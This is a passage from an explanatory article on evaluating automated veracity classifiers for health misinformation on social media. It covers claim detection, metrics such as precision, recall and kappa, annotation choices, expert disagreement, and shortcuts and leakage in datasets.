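# Automated veracity classifiers for social-media posts: how to evaluate them and where they fail on health topics

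## What an automated veracity classifier does

An automated veracity classifier is a program that labels a social-media post true or false, or scores how likely it is to be false. Researchers build such programs because checking by hand is slow. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) that a professional fact-checker can spend hours or days on a single claim. Judging health posts also often takes medical knowledge that neither the reader nor the moderator has.

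### One post, step by step

Take an invented post: "Day 30 on turmeric and I feel amazing. It lowers cholesterol better than statins, and my doctor never told me!" (Statins are the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs.)

The program first has to find the claim, a single statement that someone could check against evidence. A post may contain none, one or many. "I feel amazing" reports a personal experience, and Guo and colleagues class such statements as uncheckable because nobody can collect the evidence. The remark about the doctor is uncheckable for the same reason. Clinical trials can support or refute the remaining statement, "turmeric lowers cholesterol better than statins". *ContextClaim* (2026) explains that pipelines do this filtering early because the later steps take a lot of computation to run on every post. Some pipelines also compare the claim with a database of finished fact-checks,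 a step that the survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) calls claim matching. If someone has already checked the turmeric claim, the program can reuse the verdict.

The next step, retrieving evidence, is optional. The program would search medical literature or the web for passages on turmeric, statins and cholesterol. Without this step, it has only the wording of the post and perhaps some data about the account, and Guo and colleagues warn that such surface patterns fail to catch well-presented misinformation. Skipping retrieval was nonetheless common for years. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis in which only 31% of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

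The program then produces a score, say 0.83, estimating the probability that the claim is false. When a program uses evidence, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because most systems never assess whether the evidence is sound. Many systems add a third label for claims with too little evidence to decide. If a post contains several claims, the designer needs a rule for combining their scores. The simplest rule gives the post the score of the claim rated most likely to be false.

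Finally, the program flags the post if its score is above a threshold, which the operator chooses. The program flags the turmeric post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Some systems also write a justification. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a recurring set of shared research tasks on fact-checking, with a new final step of writing a whole fact-checking article.

### Four things that are not veracity

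**Check-worthiness** is whether a claim is worth the effort of checking. A claim about how many people caught COVID-19 last month is worth checking whether it turns out true or false, while "water is wet" is not. In *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) had annotators judge check-worthiness and falsity separately, as part of a set of seven questions about widely shared tweets from March 2020. Of 305 English tweets with a verifiable claim, annotators thought that 160 merited a professional fact-checker, but only 37 seemed to them probably or definitely false. Even if all 37 were among the 160, the annotators did not think the other 123 check-worthy tweets, about three in four, were false.

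The annotators also judged posts by how they looked. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021), which uses a similar set of questions, instructs annotators to judge by style, metadata and the credibility of cited sources, without checking the facts. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict which posts look false to a reader.

**Source credibility** is a property of whoever published the claim. *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System* (Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues, 2022) divides health classifiers into two families. Veracity-based classifiers learn from labels that record whether a trusted source confirms or refutes a claim. Criteria-based classifiers learn from signs of quality, such as the reliability of the website or whether an article mentions a treatment's harms, and their results don't measure truth. The two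 are easy to confuse. ReCOVery, a widely used dataset of COVID-19 news, labels each item by its outlet's ratings, without an expert check of the item itself. A correct report on a poorly rated site is therefore labelled "unreliable", and a classifier can be scored as correct for recognising the site.

**Stance** is whether a text supports a claim, rejects it or merely reports it. "Turmeric can't replace your statins" shares most of its vocabulary with the invented post but takes the opposite stance. Stance can help a classifier only after someone has settled whether the claim is true. For example, one COVID-19 system in the systematic review *Automatic detection of health misinformation* (Schlicht, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) matches a post to a list of known misconceptions and then tests whether the post agrees with them. Tone is an even weaker guide. *Big data analytics and sentiment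 analysis for health misinformation detection* (Shahzad, Javeed and colleagues, 2026) points out that accurate and misleading health posts can both be cheerful or angry.

**AI origin** is whether a machine wrote the text. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a detector that works from writing style could also separate truth from falsehood. The researchers had a language model called Grover answer questions about CNN articles, labelled each answer true or false by hand, and trained a detector to predict the labels. It was 71% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a second test, they added and removed the word "not" in New York Times articles. The detector was 53% accurate when an article had two such changes and 65% accurate when it had six or ten. Yet the same kind of detector could spot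 a single machine-written sentence inside a human article with high accuracy. These 2019 scores are weak evidence about current detectors, but the detector failed because a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style, and that still applies.

Readers also confuse where content came from with whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites experiments in which people rated identical text as less accurate when it carried an "AI-generated" label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made participants more sceptical of true claims that came with those images, and more receptive to false claims that came with human-made ones.

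### Three generations of system

The oldest systems represent each post as a list of word frequencies, usually giving less weight to words that appear in many posts, and add features chosen by the designer. A standard algorithm such as logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each word and feature. In *Health Misinformation Detection in the Social Web*, Di Sotto and Viviani (2022) combined word frequencies with 119 features: 25 for style, 38 for emotion, 4 for medical and commercial vocabulary and links, 36 for how the post spread and 16 for the users who spread it. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random genuine item above a random non-genuine one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Word frequencies plus all the features reached 0.90 on CoAID, a set of COVID-19 news and claims, but only about 0.7 on FakeHealth, which consists of expert-reviewed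 health journalism. On CoAID, the user features alone reached 0.85 without using the text of the post, so a classifier's high score may not depend on what the posts say.

Fine-tuned transformers came next. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word by numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "cures" is represented differently in "turmeric cures it" and "nothing cures it". Developers first train a model such as BERT on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled posts so that it outputs the label. Schlicht and colleagues found that these models tended to outperform other deep learning methods, and that deep learning outperformed feature-based methods on short, informal social-media text. The drawbacks they list are a cap on text length, the computing power required, and the likely need to retrain when a new epidemic brings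 new terms. Most such classifiers still use only the post, without any outside evidence. Feature-based models remain in use, partly because they are easy to build and make a good baseline.

The newest systems use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can be asked in plain words to judge a post. It needs no task-specific training, although the operator still needs labelled posts for testing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education*, gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 82 texts about hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and had each model sort them into rumours and accurate information. Without search, an LLM's answer depends on what it learned in training. With search, one model can run the whole pipeline. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models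 in Fact-Checking* (2026), the LLM splits a claim into smaller ones, gathers and summarises evidence, and writes a justification with its verdict. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) proposes skipping the search when the model is both certain and consistent in its reasoning. This saves money, but a model can be certain of an answer that is out of date, which is a risk when health advice has changed since its training.

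### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose experts have labelled 100 posts and found 20 of them false. Their labels are the reference labels, the standard against which the tester scores the classifier. With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 24 posts. A confusion matrix sets its answers against the reference labels:

| | Flagged as false | Left unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: false | 16 | 4 | 20 |
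| Reference label: not false | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

All the basic rates come from these four inner cells. Suppose the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, and the classifier then flags only 10 posts, 9 of which are false.

| Measure | Meaning | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts that the classifier gets right | (16 + 72) / 100 = 88% | (9 + 79) / 100 = 88% |
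| Precision | Of the flagged posts, the share that are false | 16 / 24 = 67% | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Recall | Of the false posts, the share that the classifier flags | 16 / 20 = 80% | 9 / 20 = 45% |
| Specificity | Of the posts that are not false, the share left unflagged | 72 / 80 = 90% | 79 / 80 = 99% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, yet at the 0.9 threshold the classifier misses more than half of the false posts. It would miss the turmeric post, which scored 0.83. A program that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate here. Precision can also mislead, because it falls when false posts are rarer in the real stream than in the test set.

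F1 depends on which class the tester treats as the target, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing that class. The target in the table is "false", but Di Sotto and Viviani use genuine information as the target. Doing the same with the first matrix gives a precision of 72/76, a recall of 72/80 and an F1 of 0.92 instead of 0.73, although the classifier's answers haven't changed.

### The size of the field and its uses

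Schlicht and colleagues searched the computer-science literature in April 2022 and selected 43 papers on detecting health misinformation. Of these, 67% studied social media and 72% used only English text. More than half dealt with a pandemic (the review reports both 56% and 58%). Of the 19 public datasets, 14 were devoted to COVID-19. The review does not tabulate scores, so it gives no typical level of performance.

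A later scoping review by Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation*, covers 63 studies published between January 2017 and March 2025. Only 17 of them reported how well an algorithm performed. The review highlights accuracies of above 97% for a classifier that combined text, images and metadata to recognise anti-vaccine posts on Instagram, and 93.5% for a hybrid model built on BERT. These are selected results on different datasets, and the review does not pool them into an average. High accuracy can also hide a large number of missed posts. Cianciulli and colleagues describe moving such models into working public-health settings as a central challenge. Their count probably understates the number of relevant studies, because their search required the term "public health" and may have missed engineering papers.

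More than half of those 63 studies were about monitoring, where health agencies follow public conversation to catch new narratives early. Veracity classifiers have three more direct uses. In a moderation queue, the score determines which posts a human moderator sees first, and readers never see it. Chatbots such as Grok on X give a verdict to anyone who asks. In the review, 21% of interactions with one COVID-19 chatbot, CoronaAI, addressed queries related to misinformation. AI programs also draft notes for Community Notes, the system on X that shows a context note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A wrongly flagged post in a queue takes a few minutes of a moderator's time, but the same error in a chatbot's reply is much more serious because a patient reads that sound medical advice is false.

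## Deciding which posts count as true or false

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the reference labels used to test it. Before labeling begins, evaluators have to decide whether to label claims or whole posts, what "false" means, how many labels to offer, who will assign them and how to handle disagreements between annotators. These choices can change a score a great deal even when the classifier's answers stay the same.

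### Claims or whole posts

The invented turmeric post contained one claim that trials could settle, but real posts often contain several. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) checked 1,448 medical claims from 572 tweets, an average of about 2.5 per tweet. Only 201 tweets had exactly one claim, and one had 14. The annotators found evidence that at least partly refuted 98 of the claims. These tended to appear in tweets with supported or unverifiable claims, and rarely with other refuted claims.

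The proportion labelled false depends on whether the labels apply to claims or whole posts. In this dataset, 7% of claims are refuted. If a single refuted claim makes the whole tweet false, as many as 98 of the 572 tweets (17%) are false. Labels for whole posts suit moderators, who usually have to keep or remove the whole post. But these labels don't record which claim was wrong, so a classifier trained on them may learn to treat the accurate parts of a false post as signs of falsehood.

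A claim cut from a post can lose the context that gave it its meaning. In *Improving medical experts' efficiency of misinformation detection* (Nabożny, Balcerzak and colleagues, 2022), nine doctors judged about 10,000 sentences from online health articles, one at a time. They could reveal the neighbouring sentences if they needed them, and did so for 27% of the sentences they judged non-credible and 19% of those they judged credible. A reasonable compromise is to show annotators the full post while they label each claim, and then derive the post's label from the claim labels by a written rule.

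### What "false" means

In June 2022 the American Medical Association adopted a definition of medical misinformation as health claims that are wrong or misleading, judged by "the best available scientific evidence at the time". *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024) quotes this definition, which annotators can read in at least three ways.

Under the strictest definition, a claim is false only if evidence contradicts it, as with "Vaccines cause autism." A looser definition also includes claims that nobody has good evidence for, such as a claim that an untested herbal remedy works, though it might turn out to be true. The broadest definition adds claims that conflict with current medical guidance or push people towards harmful decisions, even if the claims are accurate. Nabożny's team gives the example of a warning that statins deplete the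 body of coenzyme Q10, which benefits the heart and muscles. The researchers consider the warning factually correct but expect doctors to object to it because it could put patients off a drug whose benefits to them far outweigh this risk.

The broadest definition of misinformation can include posts that contain no false statement. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (dos Santos, Reis and colleagues, 2026), medical professionals labelled Brazilian WhatsApp messages as misinformation or non-misinformation. One message they labelled as misinformation says that China has admitted its COVID-19 vaccines are not highly effective. Another reads, "Who knows if it was some vaccine that went wrong?" The first resembles a news headline, and the second makes no checkable claim. Dos Santos and colleagues explain that such messages can encourage distrust through insinuation, framing or selective facts.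 Of the 20 models they tested, 16 classified each of these messages as non-misinformation. The test counted those answers as errors, but they might have been correct under the strictest definition.

It helps to label accuracy and harm separately, as the RELIANCE dataset does. It also helps to define true and false in the annotators' instructions and to date every label, since evidence and guidance change. Datasets differ in how they label outdated information. Nabożny's instructions class an outdated statement as non-credible, while PUBHEALTH, a large dataset of health claims, puts the rating "outdated" under "mixture".

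### How many labels to offer

For *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) built PUBHEALTH from fact-checking and news websites. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. HealthVer, from *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, does something similar for COVID-19 claims from the web. Two smaller datasets are closer to what ordinary people ask and post. *CoVERT* (2022) covers tweets, and *HealthFC* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2023) covers claims that began as questions from the public.

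| Dataset | What has a label | Labels | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 claims | True, false, mixture, unproven | Mostly journalists and fact-checkers |
| SciFact | Pairs of a claim and an abstract | Supports, refutes, no information | Annotators who had not written the claim |
| HealthVer | 14,330 pairs of a claim and a piece of evidence | Supports, refutes, neutral | Human annotators |
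| CoVERT | 300 tweets | Supports, refutes, not enough information | Three crowd workers per tweet |
| HealthFC | 750 claims | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Medical experts |

Datasets can use similar labels for different judgements. SciFact uses "no information" when a particular abstract doesn't settle the claim. HealthFC uses "not enough information" when the experts found no conclusive evidence in any clinical trial, which is a much stronger statement.

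PUBHEALTH's labels are particularly mixed. Its source websites used 141 different ratings, which Kotonya and Toni merged into four. "Misattributed" became "false", so a medically correct statement credited to the wrong person counts as false. Health News Review, a site that assesses health journalism, rates the reliability of stories in stars. The researchers converted up to two stars into "false", three into "mixture" and four or five into "true", although a poorly reported story can still be true. These conversions supply 839 of the 3,570 "false" labels, or 24%. The researchers also assumed that headlines from Associated Press and Reuters were true, and these account for 4,103 of the 6,176 "true" labels, about two in three.

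Many testers then reduce the labels to two. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) keeps only the 9,088 PUBHEALTH claims labeled "true" or "false". *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) leaves out every claim with too little evidence, which reduces CoVERT from 300 claims to 264 and HealthFC from 750 to 327.

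A test that includes only true and false claims is easier than the real task, because the classifier never has to identify claims that fit neither label. For example, PUBHEALTH contains the claim that expired boxes of pancake mix are dangerously toxic. Mouldy mix can cause a life-threatening allergic reaction, but mix that is merely past its date is not inherently dangerous to healthy people. PUBHEALTH labels the claim "mixture", so a true-or-false test would drop it.

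Suppose a classifier can answer only "supported" or "refuted", and it correctly labels 294 (90%) of the 327 HealthFC claims that remain once the undecidable ones are removed. Its accuracy on all 750 claims would be 39%, because both answers are wrong for the other 423. An operator can't remove undecidable posts from a live stream before the classifier sees them.

Merging labels avoids the loss of data but changes what the classifier is tested on. *GraphCheck* (2025) combines PUBHEALTH's "false", "mixture" and "unproven" into a single "unsupport" label. Across the whole of PUBHEALTH, 5,656 claims fall into that merged group, and 2,086 of them (37%) were originally labelled "mixture" or "unproven". A classifier that labels these 2,086 claims "unsupport" is scored as correct, but a platform that then displayed "false" beside them would contradict their original labels.

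### Who annotates, and how to measure agreement

Doctors know more than crowd workers, but their time is expensive. The doctors in Nabożny's study needed about 30 seconds per sentence. Annotators who have to find and read studies take far longer, so many projects rely on students, crowd workers or journalists' verdicts.

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by having several people label the same posts. The raw share of matching labels is a poor guide when false posts are rare, because two annotators who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

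kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose that two annotators label 100 posts, and each calls 10 of them false:

| | B: false | B: not false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not false | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

For example, two annotators might each call 10 of 100 posts false and agree on 90 posts overall. By chance, they would both say "false" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both say "not false" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, or 82% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low figure reflects a real problem, since the annotators agree on only 5 of the 15 posts that at least one of them calls false.

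By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

Annotators tend to agree more when the task is narrower. SciFact's annotators saw one claim and one abstract, and reached a kappa of 0.75 on 232 pairs that a second person labelled independently. CoVERT's crowd workers had to find their own evidence for each tweet, and their kappa averaged 0.44. At least two workers cited the same source for only 78 of the 300 tweets. In one case, workers cited the same page about COVID-19 and hearing loss but disagreed about whether it supported the claim.

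Medical knowledge may help less than one would expect. Wührl and colleagues asked ten people with a biomedical background and nine computational linguistics students to check the same ten claims using PubMed, a database of medical papers. Average kappa was 0.22 among the experts and 0.24 among the students. The two groups' majority labels agreed with a kappa of 0.65, so voting seems to have removed a lot of individual noise. This is weak evidence against using experts, because the study covered only ten claims and the experts worked online and anonymously. The experts also relied on a wider range of papers, and their majority found support for two claims that the students' majority considered unverifiable.

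### Five clinicians and the same ten abstracts

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well experts could do the job that people expect of an automatic fact-checker. They took claims from Reddit forums about particular health conditions. Each claim linked an intervention, such as a drug or a food, to an outcome, often implicitly. For every claim, software retrieved ten abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance.

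Five clinical experts each assessed 20 claims in rounds of ten, five and five. For each claim, they rated how relevant each abstract was, then chose one of six labels for the evidence as a whole: supports, partially supports, inconclusive, partially refutes, refutes, or no relevant abstracts. They could also give a separate verdict from their own clinical knowledge. Each claim took an expert about 20 minutes.

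The researchers discussed disagreements with the experts and revised the instructions between rounds. Before the last round, they used one LLM to filter out claims that no trial could test and another to spell out the population, intervention and outcome in each remaining claim.

Agreement was still low in the final round, with a kappa of 0.124 for overall support. Five experts each judged five claims, and 20 of the 25 judgements were "no relevant abstracts". The experts largely agreed on whether an abstract studied the right intervention (kappa 0.714), but not on whether it measured the right outcome (0.200) or was relevant overall (0.155). When they used their own clinical knowledge, kappa was −0.184. Revising the task did not clearly improve agreement. Kappa for overall support had been 0.191 in the first round and −0.011 in the second, on different claims.

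Five claims are too few for a stable estimate, and the uneven distribution of labels also lowers kappa. When 80% of judgements fall under one label, experts would agree at least 64% of the time by chance. All five experts chose "no relevant abstracts" for three of the five claims, which is more agreement than a kappa of 0.124 might suggest. The relevance ratings cover 50 abstracts and provide somewhat stronger evidence that experts can read the same trials differently.

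### Why the experts could not reach a verdict

Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why trials often can't settle a claim. Some claims contain no intervention to test. Some trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke. Others would be infeasible because they need an unlikely combination of patients, treatment and outcome. And some would be of so little use to medicine that nobody runs them.

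One of the final five posts illustrates another problem. A Reddit user with ADHD wrote that their medication "kind of stops working" in the last ten days of their menstrual cycle. Their doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, but the user was wary of side effects. They had heard that certain herbs "are proven to be helping with regulating the cycle" and wondered whether these might help with ADHD symptoms.

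The claim leaves out details that a checker needs. The user doesn't name the herbs, and the experts interpreted "regulating" in different ways, since it might mean easing symptoms or skipping periods altogether. They also thought the user started from a false premise, that the menstrual cycle affects how well the medication works. They disagreed about whether this should count against the claim about herbs. Trials of herbs for this purpose in people with ADHD are unlikely to exist.

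If a checker settled on one meaning of "regulating" and found good evidence for a particular herb, a verdict of "true" would appear to confirm the premise about the medication without answering the user's question.

Even when a post's meaning is clear, experts who agree on the facts can label it differently. Another post asks whether pineapple juice helps with sinus problems in people with cystic fibrosis. If the user means relief within a few days, the claim would be technically false. Joseph and colleagues point out that one expert could call this a minor inaccuracy, because the juice may still help slowly, while another could call it a serious falsehood, because it promotes a quick fix that doesn't work.

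These results apply best to posts like the ones the researchers chose. All five final claims came from patients discussing their own conditions, and three linked a prescription drug to a new symptom: bloating after salty food, dandruff, or premenstrual anxiety and acne. None was a widely shared falsehood. The experts also had to rely on ten trial abstracts picked by software, so some of the "no relevant abstracts" judgements may be due to a poor search or the exclusion of other kinds of study.

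Claims are often labelled "unverifiable" because annotators did not find the evidence in the time available. Wührl and colleagues let annotators search PubMed for themselves, and the annotators found no evidence for 31% of claims. They gave up if three minutes of refining the search turned up nothing, and for about a fifth of the unverifiable claims they were confident that evidence existed.

### Four medical professionals and 950 messages

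Medical annotators agreed much better in WhaVax, for which dos Santos and colleagues collected messages about vaccines from large public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. Four medical professionals each labelled 50 messages, and the team then looked for sources of ambiguity and refined the guidelines. The annotators labelled another 50 and then 300 more, reaching a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. They then labelled the 950 messages in the final dataset, with a kappa of 0.621. All four gave the same label to 646 of these messages (68%), of which 204 were misinformation and 442 were not.

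The staged training probably helped, but Joseph and colleagues also revised their protocol twice and saw no such gain. The WhaVax annotators had only two labels to choose from instead of six, and did not have to reconcile ten abstracts. They also worked on a single topic with many familiar rumours, while the Reddit claims ranged across unrelated conditions and drugs. Fairly reliable labels are therefore possible for a test on vaccine rumours, even if they aren't for a test on patients' questions.

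High agreement among annotators doesn't make their labels correct. Annotators with the same training can share a mistake, or a definition of misinformation that the classifier's users would reject.

### Settling disagreements

Majority vote is the usual way to combine several annotators' labels into one. With three annotators and three possible labels, it nearly always produces an answer. In CoVERT, all three crowd workers chose different labels for only 2 of the 300 tweets. But the final label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. Discussion among annotators can correct careless mistakes, but it may also produce a consensus that the evidence doesn't justify.

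A study with an even number of annotators also needs a rule for ties. In WhaVax, a message counts as misinformation if at least three of the four annotators say so, which gives 286 messages, or 30%. The annotators split evenly on another 84, which the researchers labelled as non-misinformation. Counting those as misinformation would have raised the total to 370, or 39%.

The tie rule could also affect the scores. In tests published in 2026, GPT-5.1 caught 93.5% of the misinformation in WhaVax with a precision of 61%, which implies about 267 correct flags and 173 wrong ones. The experts may have split evenly on up to 84 of the wrongly flagged messages. If they did so on all 84, and the researchers had counted ties as misinformation, the same answers would have given a precision of about 80%.

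Disagreement between annotators also makes a high score harder to interpret. If we treat annotator B as a classifier and score B against A's labels for the 100 posts in the kappa example, B is 90% accurate but has a precision, recall and F1 of only 0.50. A program with an F1 of 0.70 would predict A's labels better than B does. It might be better than B at judging health claims, or it might have learned A's habits, and we can't tell which from the score.

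The most useful safeguard is to publish every annotator's label, as dos Santos and colleagues do. Testers can then report results separately for unanimous and disputed posts. A classifier has clearly failed if it mislabels a post that all four experts called misinformation, but an error on a tied post may only reflect a different reading of it.

### Verdicts or dialogue

Joseph and colleagues conclude that medical fact-checking should be a conversation. Their proposed system would ask users what they mean, correct false premises and steer them towards a related question that evidence can answer, or abstain if there is none. It would also present a range of expert views instead of a single label. The experts' discussions support presenting a range of views, because experts who had chosen different labels often gave similar reasons and accepted each other's explanations as valid. Asking the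 user with the herb question what they meant by "regulating" would be more helpful than answering "false".

A conversation is less useful to everyone else who sees the post. A reader scrolling past a viral rumour won't answer clarifying questions, and a moderator with thousands of posts in a queue needs a way to rank them. Joseph and colleagues accept that speed and scale are obstacles. They suggest that a system could instead give a result for each possible meaning of a claim, or reply publicly in a forum, but they haven't tested any version of the idea.

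Some claims need no clarification. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) quote a Reddit user who refused a mammogram "because it is the squishing that causes cancer". The claim is specific and wrong, and it could lead someone to skip cancer screening. In the WhaVax dataset, all four annotators called 204 messages misinformation, more than a fifth of the total. Ambiguity in other posts is a poor reason to leave messages like these without a verdict. A verdict can also come with an explanation. Song and colleagues trained language models to write replies to health misinformation for readers with low, medium or high health literacy.

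The evidence favours using true-or-false labels for specific claims that experts can settle, and a different response for the rest. A classifier would then have to tell the two apart, which may be difficult. In a 2024 study, Wührl and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to predict from a claim's wording whether annotators would find evidence. It recognised only 18% of the unverifiable claims. RoBERTa is a small model and had fewer than 1,200 training examples, so this result is weak evidence about current LLMs. Testers can find out whether a newer model does better only if they keep unverifiable claims in the test set.

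## Collecting posts and separating training from test data

After defining the labels, evaluators collect posts and split them into training and test sets. Mistakes at either step usually raise the model's score. A badly collected dataset contains shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in that dataset but have no bearing on whether the claim is true. If the posts are badly split, information about the test answers reaches the model before the test, which is called leakage.

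### Learning the source instead of the truth

False posts are a minority in most streams, so finding them by reading random posts takes a long time. Many researchers instead copy false items from fact-checking websites and true ones from official or news accounts. The false and true items then have different writers with different habits. A news agency may link to its own site and name the officials it quotes, while a fact-checker may reduce a rumour to one blunt sentence.

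Suppose a dataset has 500 false posts from a fact-checking site, 450 true posts from news accounts and 50 true posts from ordinary users. A program that labels everything in news style true and everything else false gets 95% of the posts right, but it mislabels all 50 true posts from ordinary users. On a platform where ordinary users write most of the posts, it would label nearly everything false.

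COVID19-FNIR follows this recipe, with false items from fact-checkers and true items from the verified accounts of news publishers. In *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, Sikosana (2026) trained nine systems on its 7,249 items, and separately on CONSTRAINT, a set of COVID-19 posts from a 2021 shared task. Five were small neural networks that read a post as a sequence of words, and a sixth, the ensemble, averaged their answers. The other three used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. One of these, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each such feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The scores are macro-F1, the average of F1 over the true and false classes:

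| System | COVID19-FNIR | CONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Five neural networks, one at a time | 0.994 to 0.996 | 0.906 to 0.917 |
| Ensemble of the five | 0.996 | 0.927 |
| Linear SVM | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Random forest | 0.985 | 0.924 |

On COVID19-FNIR, the SVM got about 4 of 1,088 test items wrong. A model that adds up word weights cannot check a medical claim, so the true and false items must differ in their wording. Sikosana suspects that this difference comes from how the dataset was assembled, and that is probably right. But the experiment did not test the effect of source alone, and the two classes may also differ in subject, for instance if rumours are about cures and news posts are about case numbers.

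On CONSTRAINT, the SVM made about 91 errors on 2,140 test posts and the ensemble about 155. This is good evidence that a more complex model isn't automatically better. It is only weak evidence that simple models are better at judging health claims, because the networks started with no knowledge of language and passed over the training posts only twice, and Sikosana didn't test pretrained transformers or LLMs. The SVM also trained on 8,557 posts, compared with 6,417 for the networks, because Sikosana added the validation set (posts kept aside for tuning a model) to its training data.

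The networks also ranked differently on the two datasets. The best single network on COVID19-FNIR came fourth of five on CONSTRAINT, but the COVID19-FNIR ranking means very little because the best and worst networks were only about one test item apart. Sikosana never trained a system on one dataset and tested it on the other, so neither score measures how well the systems would do on new material.

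### Keywords, dates and claims nobody can judge

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) looked for problems like these across the field. They collected 75 datasets and examined 45 of them more closely, 36 made up of short claims and 9 of longer passages.

For their keyword test, they gave a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, after removing words such as "the". They flagged twelve datasets, even though these words shouldn't reveal much, because people use words like "vaccine" in both true and false posts. On IFND, an Indian news dataset, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. IFND's true items come from news outlets and its false ones mostly from fact-checking columns. The classifier scored 77% on the COVID-19 dataset MM-COVID and 61% on CoAID, compared with about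 50% for guessing on both. Di Sotto and Viviani used CoAID when they got good results from user features alone.

TruthSeeker2023 shows how a keyword shortcut arises. Its makers took about 1,400 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and searched Twitter for tweets with the same keywords, collecting 180,000 tweets, or roughly 130 per claim. As a result, tweets containing "vaccines", "immunity" or "pfizer" are consistently labeled "false", while those containing "marijuana" are always labeled "true". A classifier trained on this dataset could flag correct vaccine advice just because it mentions vaccines.

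A dataset that passes the keyword test may still contain wording that reveals which claims are false. COVID-Fact passed, but its true claims come from Reddit and its false ones were generated by software. If the software produces distinctive phrasing, a classifier could learn to recognize it, and a test on 40 common words would probably miss the problem.

The time test works the same way, except that the classifier is given only an item's date or the first digits of a tweet's ID, which encode when it was posted. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, two popular rumour datasets, this classifier achieved an F1 above 80%. GPT-4-0125, a version from January 2024, was given the tweets themselves and scored between 49% and 67%, depending on which of the two datasets was used and whether the model could search the web. Timing predicts the label when researchers collect true and false items in different periods.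 Most of the datasets contain no dates, so Thibault and colleagues couldn't run this test on them.

Their most worrying result is that many claims lacked the information needed to judge them. Eight expert annotators read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and rated whether the text gave enough information to assess the claim. For example, "The senator said the earth is flat" doesn't identify the senator. All eight found that at least half of the claims they read were impossible to assess without a search for evidence. Even assuming a web search, most datasets fell below 75% assessable claims, a threshold the researchers considered generous. These included the health datasets CoAID, COVID-Fact, FakeCovid and PubHealthTab.

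These items have a "true" or "false" label, unlike claims labelled as undecidable, but have lost the context that justified it. A classifier can label them correctly only by guessing or by using a shortcut, so when two classifiers are compared, the one that is better at using shortcuts may score higher.

Lost context can also lower a classifier's score unfairly. PolitiFact rated one statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the dataset LIAR-New kept only the statement, which is true on its own. Two experts reviewed 100 cases in which GPT-4 with web search disagreed with LIAR-New's labels, and agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 55 of them.

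### Removing duplicates

The default way to split a dataset is to assign posts at random to training and test sets. This works if the posts are independent, but people on social media often copy one another. If one copy of a post lands in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier can classify the test copy correctly just by memorizing the label.

Duplicates are common in news articles too. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) presents misinfo-general, a benchmark that tests misinformation classifiers on unfamiliar material. About 1.5 million of the 6.7 million articles in the initial collection were duplicates.

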